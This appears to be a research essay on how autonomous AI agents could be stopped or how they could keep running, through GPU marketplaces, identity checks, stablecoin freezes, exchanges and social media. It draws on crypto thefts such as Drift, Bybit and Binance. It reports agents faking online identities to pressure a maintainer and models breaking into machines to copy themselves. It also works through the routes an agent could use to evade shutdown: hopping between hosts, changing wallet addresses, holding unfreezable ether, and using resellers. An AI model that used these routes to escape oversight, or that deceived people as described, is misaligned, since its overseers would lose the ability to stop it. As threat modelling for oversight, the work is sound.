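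In November 2022 the German company Hetzner was removing blockchain services from its machines. Horn (2022), in *Week in Review With Greg Osuri*, mentions the removals while promoting a coming Akash feature for running Solana nodes, and reports that interest in hosting such nodes had risen sharply over the previous weeks. Akash had an obvious commercial reason to say so, but the episode illustrates how, when one company turns customers away, another can try to win them.

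Hetzner's decision also affected a whole category of customers, including any who had caused no trouble. A company that owns a data centre may find it simpler to enforce a rule against a category than to judge each tenant. Such a rule could have a large effect on a GPU marketplace, because some hosts may rent machines or space from such a company. If the company removed a host, all of the host's tenants would lose service too. The agent's owner, if it had one, might never learn which tenant had caused the complaint.

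### Whether identity checks would keep an agent out

GPU marketplaces matter less if an agent can sign up with an ordinary cloud company. When Black and colleagues introduced RepliBench in 2025, identity verification was one of the main obstacles for the models they tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

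In AISI's tests, the strongest models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early steps of replication, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it there. AISI grouped identity checks with buying computing power, so its results do not show whether the checks alone had become easier. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success with a real bank or cloud company.

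Experiments by Air and colleagues showed that models had become better at installing copies by May 2026. But the models in that study broke into the machines they used, so they never had to pay a host or prove their identity. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model because they could not access their own parameters. A copy of Qwen needs hardware that can run the model, so small rented servers are less useful to it.

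Another incident suggests that agents may be willing to invent people. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine test, agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). Inventing a commenter is much easier than passing a passport check, but a fake identity of this kind might be enough for a service that asks only for a name and an email address.

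Governments could require stricter checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. Such a rule would be most useful against ordinary clouds and resellers such as Singularity Cloud, because the conventional company supplying the reseller could insist that the reseller identify its customers.

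It is harder to say who would check a tenant on Akash, because tenants place orders through the blockchain, hosts run the machines, and Overclock Labs arranges much of the GPU supply without necessarily owning any of it. A government could require the larger hosts in its own country to verify tenants, but an agent could then accept bids only from hosts in other countries. The checks would still reduce the number of GPUs available to the agent and might raise the price.

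### Does a market with many hosts have a chokepoint?

Any host can evict an agent, but no host can prevent it from renting from the next one. As an illustration, suppose that each of Akash's 61 hosts would refuse a particular agent with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would accept it is

1 − 0.9^61 ≈ 99.8%

so even a very unpopular agent would almost certainly find a machine. Refusals by separate hosts are close to useless unless nearly all of them take part.

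An agent that needs a scarce GPU has a much lower chance of finding a willing host. If only five hosts have one, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If one company effectively decides for four of the five, only two independent decisions remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Akash has no published figures on how its GPUs are divided among hosts, but the subsidised contracts suggest that the smaller numbers are more realistic for large GPUs than 61 is.

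Evictions also have to be frequent to disrupt an agent much. If bids arrive within two minutes and the program starts within another minute, an agent evicted once a day would be offline for about three minutes a day, or 0.2% of the time. Downloading a large model would add to the delay, as would a shortage of bids like the one Nanos and colleagues encountered. The estimate also assumes that the agent keeps a copy of its files and wallet key elsewhere.

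Someone pursuing an agent could use the public ledger to follow it from host to host and send each host a complaint. This works best when the agent keeps using the same address. It also depends on hosts reading the complaints, and most have automated their bidding to avoid considering tenants individually. If hosts shared a list of refused addresses, their software could reject the agent automatically. Such a list would cost little to run and would rarely affect innocent tenants, but an agent could evade it by changing its address, unless investigators traced the money to the new one.

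An agent that needs only a small server will very likely find a host willing to rent it one. For an agent that needs several large GPUs, the realistic chokepoint is the small group of Overclock Labs, the larger hosts and the data centres they use. This group could act within hours if its members agreed to, whereas persuading 61 separate hosts might take longer than the average lease. An agent that could run on a smaller model, or buy its model calls from a company like Venice.ai, would avoid this chokepoint.

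## The Drift theft of April 2026: freezing stablecoins

An agent that can choose among dozens of hosts still has to pay them, usually in stablecoins. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation (Weeks and Kharif, 2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*). Either company can freeze an address within minutes, but they have applied very different standards for doing so. The cases that show this involve thieves, scammers and ordinary businesses, not AI agents.

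### What a freeze does

A stablecoin's contract is essentially a table of addresses and balances. A transfer lowers one balance and raises another. Before making the change, Circle's contract checks both addresses against a blocklist and rejects the transfer if either is on it. Only an address that Circle controls can add or remove entries. Circle can block an address without the holder's private key or any warning.

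Tether's contract on Ethereum blocks payments out of a frozen address but not into it. Several Tether keyholders have to sign before a freeze takes effect. Their signatures appear on the public ledger one at a time, so whoever controls the address may be able to move the money after seeing the first signature and before the last.

A freeze covers one token at one address on one blockchain, and the address can still hold and spend ether. Large freezes therefore have to be repeated across many addresses and blockchains. *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reports that after a theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the US Justice Department sought forfeiture of $1.1 billion in frozen USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains.

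Freezing takes money away from the holder without giving it to anyone else. Tether's contract also lets the company destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue the same number to a victim or the police. Tether told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that it had reissued $1.1 billion of its tokens this way.

Circle says it cannot do the same with USDC. In August 2025 a county court in Wisconsin ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local man, and Circle complied immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and send new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it could not, and state prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanour for disobeying the order. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction. A tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Circle has since told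 the court that it reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors under which it could freeze some tokens permanently and compensate the victims.

A freeze is enough if the goal is only to stop an agent. But victims usually have to pay lawyers to get one, and they have less reason to do that if they may never recover the money.

### Sixteen businesses and a public bridge

On 23 March 2026 Circle froze 16 addresses at once. A federal court in New York had ordered the freeze in a civil case whose details are sealed. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) gives a day-by-day account. The addresses belonged mostly to online casinos, currency brokers and payment companies that were serving customers at the time. None of the owners was under sanctions, and nobody had identified any of them as a hacker. They received no notice.

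One blocked address belonged to a smart contract run by the DFINITY Foundation, rather than to a business. The contract moves tokens between Ethereum and another blockchain, the Internet Computer. It holds the tokens of thousands of users at that single address, and Circle's blocklist applies to whole addresses, not to individual users. Every withdrawal of USDC from the Internet Computer to Ethereum therefore failed, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuit.

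AMLBot, which sells blockchain tracing, thinks the mistake came from software that groups addresses by the payments between them. Because so many people use a shared contract, it can look like part of a suspect's network. Catching the error required checking each address by hand, which apparently neither the plaintiffs' analysts nor Circle nor the court did. DFINITY's public documentation identified the contract.

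On 26 March, Circle began to lift the freeze, first for a casino that held 130,966 USDC. The bridge was still blocked that day. AMLBot found no established way to appeal, so the owners had to wait for Circle to change its mind or for the court to intervene.

This gives an agent some protection if it keeps its money in a large shared contract, such as a lending pool, because freezing the pool would hurt the other depositors. The protection isn't complete. Circle froze the USDC held by the Tornado Cash contracts in 2022 even though many ordinary people used them, and in March it froze a bridge, apparently without knowing what it was.

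### Six hours on 1 April

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. In a statement quoted by Garcia (2026) in *latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*, the company blamed the theft on "durable nonces", a Solana feature that lets people sign a transaction now and submit it much later. The attackers used this feature to seize the powers of Drift's Security Council, the group that administers the platform.

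According to Unchained (2026), the thieves had prepared by inventing a token and trading it with themselves until Drift's price feeds registered it as valuable. Once they controlled an administrator's key, they listed the token on Drift, raised the withdrawal limits and emptied the vaults.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Attackers take about $285 million from Drift in 12 minutes |
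| 1 April, over about six hours | They move about $232 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum, in more than 100 transfers over Circle's own bridge |
| 3 April | The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT publishes a list of cases in which Circle did little or nothing |
| 10 April | Circle publishes its explanation |
| 14 April | Investors file a class action against Circle |

Circle did not freeze the money during the transfers. Gizmodo (2026) and The Defiant's *Should Circle Have Frozen the Drift Exploit Funds?* both report this, and Circle did not dispute it in its explanation nine days later. The attackers then converted the money into ether, which Circle cannot freeze.

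The thieves seem to have swapped other stolen tokens for USDC, even though Circle could freeze it. Unchained lists only $51.6 million of USDC among the stolen assets, but the thieves sent $232 million of it across the bridge. If both figures are right, they swapped roughly $180 million of other tokens for USDC during a theft that was already public. They may have judged that Circle was unlikely to act within a few hours. They may also have had few other ways to move so much money quickly.

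Circle had a second way to stop the thieves. Its bridge, the Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, destroys USDC on one blockchain and issues the same amount on another. Circle's servers must sign a message confirming that the original USDC was destroyed before the new tokens can be issued. They signed for the thieves more than 100 times. The Defiant argues that the bridge's lack of any compliance rules is a more serious gap than Circle's reluctance to freeze funds. A delay on very large transfers, for example, would give people time to object without anyone having to blocklist an address.

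A faster response from Circle would have made a large difference. The thieves moved $232 million off Solana over six hours, or about $39 million an hour at an even pace. If Circle had stopped the flow after 40 minutes, about $26 million would have left and $206 million would still have been on Solana. The thieves could have swapped some of that into other tokens once they noticed, so the amount Circle could have frozen is uncertain.

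### Circle's reason and the case against it

Circle says in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes money only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. It argues that this rule protects every holder from arbitrary or political interference. It accepts that the technology for faster action exists, and asks for a "safe harbor" law that would protect issuers from liability if they acted quickly against a suspected theft.

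Some lawyers and academics sympathise with Circle. Gizmodo quotes the lawyer Gabriel Shapiro, who would have given the same advice, and Omid Malekan of Columbia Business School, who objects to letting one executive's decision become the law. An issuer that froze the wrong account on its own initiative could also expect a lawsuit from the owner.

The investigator ZachXBT counts fifteen cases since 2022 in which Circle took minimal action, involving more than $420 million in stolen money. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* quotes ZachXBT's complaint that Circle had six hours to act. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026) contrasts Circle's inaction in the Drift case with its freeze of 16 business wallets nine days earlier.

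The contrast is embarrassing for Circle, but both outcomes follow from the same rule, which is to freeze funds only when a court orders it. In March Circle obeyed a court order, including its errors, and in April nobody is known to have had one. Anyone who can get an order can rely on a company that follows this rule, but the company won't freeze funds for anyone else, however obvious the theft.

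Circle's rule for freezing wallets is also somewhat unclear. Jeremy Allaire, its chief executive, said after the theft that Circle could freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts". But prosecutors in New York had told US senators in January that Circle refused police requests that lacked a court order. A Milwaukee County detective, Scott Simons, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle either declined to freeze a victim's money or received the order after the money had gone.

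The New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive, because Circle earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen when ICIJ reported. Assuming 4% interest, that would earn just under $5 million a year, which is little for a company worth about $17 billion. Circle also earns interest on tokens it hasn't frozen, so the motive could help explain why it is slow to give money back, but not why it is slow to freeze tokens.

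The class action could change issuers' incentives more than the criticism has. The *Drift Protocol Hack Lawsuit Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in Massachusetts, proposes a class of more than a hundred people. The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* (2026) summarises the investors' argument that Circle had the authority to freeze the stolen USDC and failed to use it. It is hard to say whether being able to stop a theft creates a duty to do so. If the investors win, issuers will have a strong reason to freeze first and investigate afterwards, and more innocent businesses will probably lose access to their money. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Drift has arranged a recovery package of up to $147.5 million, about half the loss.

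### Tether's looser rule

Tether sometimes freezes funds at the request of law enforcement without a court order. In the month of the Drift theft, it froze $344 million at two addresses. It had earlier frozen $182 million at five addresses linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and more than $500 million at the request of Turkish authorities investigating illegal gambling. Its T3 unit, run jointly with the Tron blockchain and the tracing company TRM Labs, says it responds to urgent requests within 24 hours, but a 24-hour response would have come about 18 hours too late for Drift.

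| | Circle (USDC) | Tether (USDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses frozen, as of early 2026 | About 372 since launch | More than 7,268 |
| Amount at those addresses | About $109 million | About $3.29 billion, from 2023 to 2025 |
| Average per address | About $293,000 | About $453,000 |
| Frozen after the Binance theft | $1.1 billion | More than $1.5 billion |
| Can destroy and reissue tokens | Says it cannot | Yes |

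The first two rows come from AMLBot, and the averages are calculated from them. A few very large cases probably raise the averages well above the typical freeze. Tether later told ICIJ the total was about $4.7 billion.

A looser rule is also less predictable. Weeks and Kharif report complaints that Tether lets some suspicious money go, holds other money indefinitely, and sometimes charges owners a fee to return it. AMLBot counts more than 2,800 Tether freezes coordinated with US law enforcement, so a large share had some other origin. The journalist Laura Shin finds it ironic that Circle, which US authorities supervise closely, does less against thieves than Tether, which is based in El Salvador and hardly supervised. Circle may do less because a closely supervised company has more to fear from freezing the wrong account.

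### Forty minutes in October

Seven months after Drift, both companies froze stolen money faster than either had promised. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, mostly within about 20 minutes. The FBI blames North Korea. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, reconstructs the evening in New York time:

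- Just after 4:00 pm, the thieves began emptying Binance's wallets.
- At 4:38 pm Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security group SEAL, suspected the worst and contacted Tether.
- Less than 30 minutes later, Tether and Circle started freezing addresses.
- At 5:15 pm Binance acknowledged a "potential security issue" in public.
- By about 5:25 pm the two companies had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion.

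The companies therefore acted before the victim had publicly confirmed a theft. Weeks and Kharif report that requests from Binance and the US government prompted them to act, and describe Circle's insistence on court orders as its policy "until recently". Circle froze about nine times as much that night as in its entire history before then. Courts acted only later. In November, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The order did not include Tether, which plans to reissue the tokens in consultation with Binance and the authorities.

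It's unclear how far this shows a new policy, because a request from the US government might count as "direction of law enforcement" under the old one. The theft was also the largest on record, and the company it was stolen from had direct access to the issuers' executives. A man in Wisconsin who loses his savings has to start with the county court, as would most people harmed by an agent.

Even this response missed more than half the money. Binance says $2.85 billion, or 45%, was frozen or intercepted. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimates that the thieves still held roughly $2.4 billion. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, lists those holdings as more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. No issuer can freeze either currency, so the issuers' speed did not affect funds the thieves took in those currencies or converted to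 them in time.

Some of the thieves also used tokens that represent deposits in other financial services. Stablecoin issuers cannot freeze these tokens directly. Reiner (2026), in *FBI*, cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that about $500,000 has been traced so far, less than a hundredth of one percent of the theft.

### What US law requires

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Such an order can come from a court or a federal agency, can require the issuer to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, and must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, after which Circle may find it harder to object that its software cannot destroy a token.

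But the Act's duty to obey orders would have required Circle to stop the Drift thieves only if somebody had obtained an order within six hours. Circle wants a safe harbour to cover cases where an order would come too late.

In April 2026, the US Treasury proposed rules that would go further by making issuers responsible for monitoring and blocking illicit payments, much as banks are. Some regulators have also suggested allowing transfers only between approved addresses with known owners. That would hinder a self-sovereign agent far more than any freeze, because the agent would need somebody to vouch for it before it could hold stablecoins. The restriction would also end the open access that makes stablecoins useful to many ordinary customers.

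### Freezing an agent's money

To freeze an agent's stablecoins, somebody has to find its address and give the issuer a reason to act while the tokens are still there. After a theft, finding the address is the easy part, because investigators can follow the money from the victim. An agent that sells things has to give its customers an address to pay, and automatons list theirs in a public directory. An agent that hides its main savings behind several other addresses would take longer to trace, and the freeze in March shows that tracing can lead to the wrong address.

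Getting an order may be harder. A court needs a claimant with a legal case, and an agent that writes articles and pays its bills has probably not wronged anybody. If it has, the harm may be too small to justify the legal costs. The average address that Circle had frozen by early 2026 held about 7,000 times the 42.17 USDC in the first automaton's wallet. Tether might act on a police request alone, but a police force with thousands of scam victims would have little reason to start with a small agent.

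A freeze can catch an agent's savings more easily than a thief's, because thieves expect pursuit and convert their money as fast as they can. An agent that pays suppliers in USDC every day may keep its savings in USDC for months. A sealed court order would give it no warning, and USDC's issuer could freeze the whole balance in one step.

The agent might still survive a freeze. It can create a new address for free and keep earning there, although customers' USDC payments to the old address would fail. It may also have prepaid credit with a supplier or receive gifts in another token. A freeze is therefore most dangerous to an agent that holds all its money in one stablecoin and has a bill due soon.

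### What it costs to hold a token nobody can freeze

An agent could hold bitcoin or ether instead of stablecoins and cheaply swap some for dollars when each bill is due. If a swap costs 0.5%, an agent that spends $15 a day would pay about 8 cents a day in fees, plus whatever the blockchain charges. An issuer could then freeze only the money for the next bill.

The main cost of holding ether instead of USDC is the risk that its price will fall. Ether was worth $2,249 on 5 November 2026, according to the price list on the news site that published Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Within a month it had fallen 27%, to about $1,644. An agent with $600 in USDC and costs of $15 a day can run for 40 days. If it had held the $600 in ether, the fall would have left it with $439, enough for 29 days. It would have needed to start with about $820 in ether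 to be sure of lasting 40 days after such a fall.

Prices also rise, so the agent might lose nothing on average. But an agent that barely covers its costs can run out of money in one bad month, before prices recover, while one with large savings can wait. The substitute is therefore riskiest for poor agents, which issuers are unlikely to pursue anyway, and most practical for a rich agent that has stolen its money.

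Even ether can sometimes be seized. Arbitrum is a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and a committee called the Security Council can change Arbitrum's rules in an emergency. Basis Desk reports that after the Binance theft, the council moved stolen assets without the thieves' private key. Base, where automatons keep their money, is a similar kind of network. To keep ether where nobody else can move it, an agent has to hold it on Ethereum itself, where each payment usually costs more.

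## The Bybit theft: exchanges as the way out to ordinary money

Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, but landlords and electricity companies rarely accept it. Anyone who wants to spend a large amount in the ordinary economy first has to sell it, usually at an exchange, which trades cryptocurrency for bank money.

Governments have concentrated their rules on exchanges because exchanges can carry them out. An exchange collects its customers' names and identity documents. It holds their deposits, so it can refuse withdrawals, and it has staff and bank accounts subject to court orders. Allen and colleagues trace the US version of this policy to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. The guidance treats "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, a regulated kind of business, but exempts "users", such as people who spend their own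 coins.

The two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, from the exchanges Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026, give some idea of how much this policy achieves, although neither was the work of an AI agent. The FBI blames both on a North Korean hacking group that it calls TraderTraitor.

### How an exchange stops a deposit

An exchange cannot refuse a transfer on the blockchain, because anyone can send money to any address. It can only refuse to credit the customer. A typical check has four steps:

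1. The exchange gives each customer a deposit address. When money arrives there, the exchange waits for the blockchain to confirm the transfer.
2. The exchange's software asks a tracing company, such as Chainalysis, Elliptic or TRM Labs, how risky the money is. The tracing company follows it back through the public ledger, looking for thefts, sanctioned addresses and mixers, which blend many people's money to hide where it came from.
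3. If the risk is low, the exchange adds the money to the customer's balance. If the risk is high, it holds the deposit and asks the customer to explain where the money came from.
4. If the explanation is poor, the exchange reports the case to the authorities and holds the money while police or a court decide what should happen to it.

The risk rating depends on how the tracing company counts stolen money. Suppose a wallet receives one stolen ether, then nine legitimate ones, and sends two to an exchange. By proportion, 10% of the deposit is stolen. If the first ether in is counted as the first out, 50% is stolen. A strict exchange might treat all of it as stolen because the wallet has received stolen money. The same deposit could therefore be accepted by one exchange and held by another. An agent that sells things to strangers can't choose who pays it, so it could have a deposit held because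 a customer paid with stolen money.

### Where the Bybit money went

On 21 February 2025, several Bybit keyholders approved what looked like a normal transfer. According to *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper about an AI tool for labelling laundered money, attackers had broken into the systems of Safe Wallet, whose software Bybit used, and altered the page on which the keyholders approved payments. The keyholders' approvals gave the attackers control of a Bybit wallet. The attackers took 401,000 ether and about 113,000 tokens that represent ether, together worth roughly $1.4 billion. The FBI put the total at about $1.5 billion.

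Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) asked exchanges, RPC providers and others to block transactions connected with the stolen money. It listed 51 addresses, although the thieves had already spread the money across thousands of addresses.

The table shows where the money went from there. The shares come from updates by Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, except for the last row, which comes from a Bybit website offering rewards for help.

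| Date | Stage | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Thieves have swapped most of the ether for other currencies | 77% | 20% | About 3% |
| 20 March | Thieves have started using mixers | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | Money leaves the mixers and reaches private buyers and brokers | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |
| Later, undated | Not stated | Not stated | Over 60% | Not stated |

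Most of the swaps went through THORChain, a network whose members jointly hold pools of several currencies. A customer sends ether to one pool and receives bitcoin from another, without opening an account. According to *Bybit CEO Says 77% of Stolen Funds From Record $1.4B Hack*, 417,348 ether, or about five-sixths of the total, went through THORChain within 11 days. *LOCARD* (2026), a paper on tracing money between blockchains, also found a surge in ether-to-bitcoin swaps from 1 to 3 March.

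The traceable share rose in the middle of March, so investigators must have found some of the missing money again. Tracing money from one blockchain to another can involve a lot of guesswork. In one of *LOCARD*'s tests, of transfers from Bitcoin to Ethereum, the tool ranked the correct match first only 15% of the time, no better than a simple rule. The correct match was always in its top 50.

But the money soon became harder to trace. ForkLog's *Ben Zhou* (2025) lists four mixers that the thieves had started using by 20 March. One of them, Wasabi, had handled 944 bitcoin, worth about $90 million, by Zhou's April update (ForkLog, 2025). The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* puts the amount that eventually disappeared at more than $868 million.

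On 4 March Zhou said that week and the next would be critical for freezing the money, because it was about to reach exchanges, brokers and private buyers. Very little was frozen there. Between 20 March and 21 April, the frozen share rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about $4 million, while the share that could no longer be traced rose by 20 points, or $280 million.

The thieves could avoid the big exchanges. According to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*, TRM Labs found that North Korea's hackers leave the cashing out to underground brokers in China. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes the researcher Michael Barnhart as saying that TraderTraitor sells its loot to these brokers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The brokers then carry the risk that the funds will be frozen. Exchange checks don't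 stop the sale, but they probably reduce what the thieves receive, because a broker who expects to lose some of the money will pay less for it.

### The exchange that refused to help

About 80,000 of the stolen ether could no longer be traced after passing through eXch, a small exchange that did not ask its customers who they were. Bybit asked eXch to block the money. eXch refused, complaining that Bybit had damaged its reputation by treating deposits from eXch as suspicious. It denied laundering money for North Korea.

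In April 2025 eXch announced it would close on 1 May. German federal police seized its servers on 30 April, along with cryptocurrency worth about €34 million. An exchange's refusal is therefore not always final, because a government can pursue the exchange's servers and owners. But the seizure came 68 days after the theft, long after the stolen ether had left. An agent that relied on such an exchange would have had more than two months to find another before losing it.

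Even a large exchange can offer a route around its own identity checks. By 4 March, about $100 million of the stolen money had passed through a service that the exchange OKX ran for people trading from their own wallets. OKX checked the identity of its account holders, but not of people who only used its tool for such trades. It suspended the tool later in March.

### Whether exchanges were faster after the Binance theft

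A much larger share of the Binance money is frozen than of the Bybit money at about the same stage:

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.4 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Time since the theft | 27 days | 24 days |
| Frozen or intercepted | About $50 million (3.5%) | $2.85 billion (45%) |

Token issuers, rather than exchanges, did most of the freezing. Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion on the first day, and Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) also lists roughly $200 million frozen by Ripple and about $29 million in tokens of World Liberty Financial. The freezes by these four issuers add up to about $2.6 billion, or 91% of the $2.85 billion, and Circle later froze more.

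The main difference between the two thefts is that the Bybit thieves took mostly ether, whereas a large part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins. The Binance thieves lost heavily when they converted the stablecoins. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one conversion of $325 million in USDT into about $285 million in ether, a loss of more than 12%. A small agent would avoid most of that loss because it would have far less to sell.

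Nobody appears to have published how much exchanges themselves held back, so we cannot tell whether they acted faster than in 2025. They may not have had much to stop yet. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, joint payments that hide who paid whom. TRM Labs' Ari Redbord says in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that any further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time.

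Exchanges will find it difficult to keep their lists of suspect addresses up to date. Greig reports that Elliptic found the thieves used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic thinks they used ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. At that rate, thieves would open about 3,450 wallets a day, so an exchange that updated its list once a day would be missing about 1,700 of them on average. If it updated the list every five minutes, it would be missing about six.

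Elliptic also warns that a wallet can pass a check and receive stolen money a few hours later. So an exchange has to keep checking after it accepts a deposit, but the customer can trade and withdraw as soon as the money is credited.

### Services that say they cannot block anyone

After the Bybit theft, the FBI also asked the operators of THORChain's nodes, the computers that run the network, to block the stolen money. Several other services replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from making a transaction.

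Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, said that node operators had no information beyond what was already public. 品傳媒's *川普：若證實北韓犯下幣安駭案將與北韓交涉 THORChain回應FBI封鎖呼籲* (2026) reports the objection that the FBI had asked the operators to block transactions, not to supply information. However, crypto research regulation lab (2026) points out that the FBI did not say which law would require the operators to block them.

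On 31 October a software fault halted swaps on THORChain and interrupted the laundering, which showed that the network could stop. Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 3 November the node operators voted to restart swaps for bitcoin, ether and five other assets, despite warnings that the thieves would use them. The operators could have left the network off for longer, so it is hard to accept that nobody could refuse.

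The operators may still be right that they can't easily refuse one customer. A halt affects everybody who uses the network, and with a new wallet every 25 seconds, a list of blocked addresses would always be out of date. They also earn fees from swaps, including the thieves'. Other supposedly decentralised services did act. The lending service Aave, for example, restricted new deposits and borrowing across its markets.

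THORChain is a poor chokepoint for stopping an agent. Its operators did not keep it closed to a group that had just stolen $6.3 billion, so they are unlikely to close it because of an agent with a few hundred dollars.

### Whether an agent is a customer at all

An agent that pays from its own wallet is a "user" under FinCEN's classification. Allen and colleagues observe that such an agent can do all its business without going through the places where the rules apply. It is also unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible if no human directs the agent's payments.

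The line between regulated businesses and ordinary users has moved before. In 2019 FinCEN classed mixers as money transmitters, on the view that running such a service amounts to operating a business. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that make payments, warns that agents making financial transactions at scale could also count as unregistered money businesses. That seems most likely for an agent that moves other people's money, while one that sells essays and pays for its server looks much more like an ordinary user.

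An exchange has to know who its customer is, and *SoK* notes that if an agent wants an account, it is unclear whether the customer would be the agent or the person who deployed it. Exchanges will probably insist on a person or a company. The agent would then need either a human sponsor, whose name would be available to investigators, or a borrowed or fake identity.

### Which agents an exchange can stop

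A thief usually wants ordinary money in the end, but an agent needs servers and model calls, which it can already buy with crypto tokens from Akash or OpenRouter, or through payment systems such as x402. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the market accepts tokens, but the number of sellers that do has clearly grown. An exchange's power over an agent depends on who needs ordinary money.

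Some agents are built to make their makers rich. The agent may run entirely on tokens, but its makers will want to exchange them for ordinary money. An exchange can freeze their deposits and tell the police who they are, which a blockchain address would not reveal. If the makers can still switch the agent off, the police can order them to. If they have locked themselves out, as tee_hee's makers did for a week, the exchange can take away their profit, but the agent will keep running. The risk of losing the profit might still discourage people from launching such agents.

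An agent whose suppliers accept only cards or bank transfers is much more exposed. It has to sell its cryptocurrency through an account in somebody's name, and an exchange that closes the account cuts off its bank money. If the agent spends $15 a day and has $105 of prepaid credit with its suppliers, it then has a week to find another exchange, a helper with a bank account, or a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency.

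Finding a supplier is getting easier. Through a reseller such as Singularity Cloud, an agent can pay in stablecoins for servers from a company that accepts only bank money. The exchange then has no leverage over the agent unless it can act through the reseller.

No exchange can directly stop an agent that relies wholly on crypto payments, because the agent has no account to close. But its suppliers, such as companies that rent out GPUs, have to pay for electricity, premises and staff mostly in ordinary money, so they have to sell some of the tokens they earn. An exchange could hold a supplier's token deposits until the supplier dropped the agent.

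This pressure would be weak if exchanges judged a deposit by the share of it that came from the agent. If a supplier sells $10,000 worth of tokens a day and $15 of that came from the agent, the agent's share is 0.15%, which few exchanges would notice or care about. On Akash the connection is even less direct, because hosts receive payment from the market's escrow account, not from the tenant's own address. An exchange that traced the tokens back only one step would see the escrow account, and would have to check the public record of leases to find the agent.

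The pressure could be strong if a government named the agent's address and exchanges treated any payment from it as a reason to hold a whole deposit. The supplier would then risk losing a day's deposit of $10,000, which is as much as the agent, at $15 a day, pays in 667 days. A sensible supplier would turn the agent away before any exchange complained.

Suppliers could do this only if they still recognised the agent after it changed its address. If it moves its savings to the new address, tracing companies can follow them. If it leaves them behind and starts again with new customers, there may be no link to follow, but it has to earn enough to pay its next bill. That would be hard for most of the agents whose earnings are public.

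## X and the ElizaOS suspension: removing an agent from social media

An agent that has to earn money to pay its bills needs people to know it exists. Truth Terminal, ai16z and the Spore.fun agents found their audiences on X (formerly Twitter). A single company runs X and can suspend an account under its own rules, without a court order.

Followers bring an agent money by buying its token or its services. Truth Terminal's posts attracted the fans who launched its memecoin. Bankr, an agent that trades cryptocurrency for its users, depends on social media even more directly, because people give it orders in short messages on X and similar services. An audience also gives an agent influence. Suspending an agent's account may be enough if it does harm through its posts, for example by libelling people or advertising a scam, but suspension would have very little effect on an agent that breaks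 into computers.

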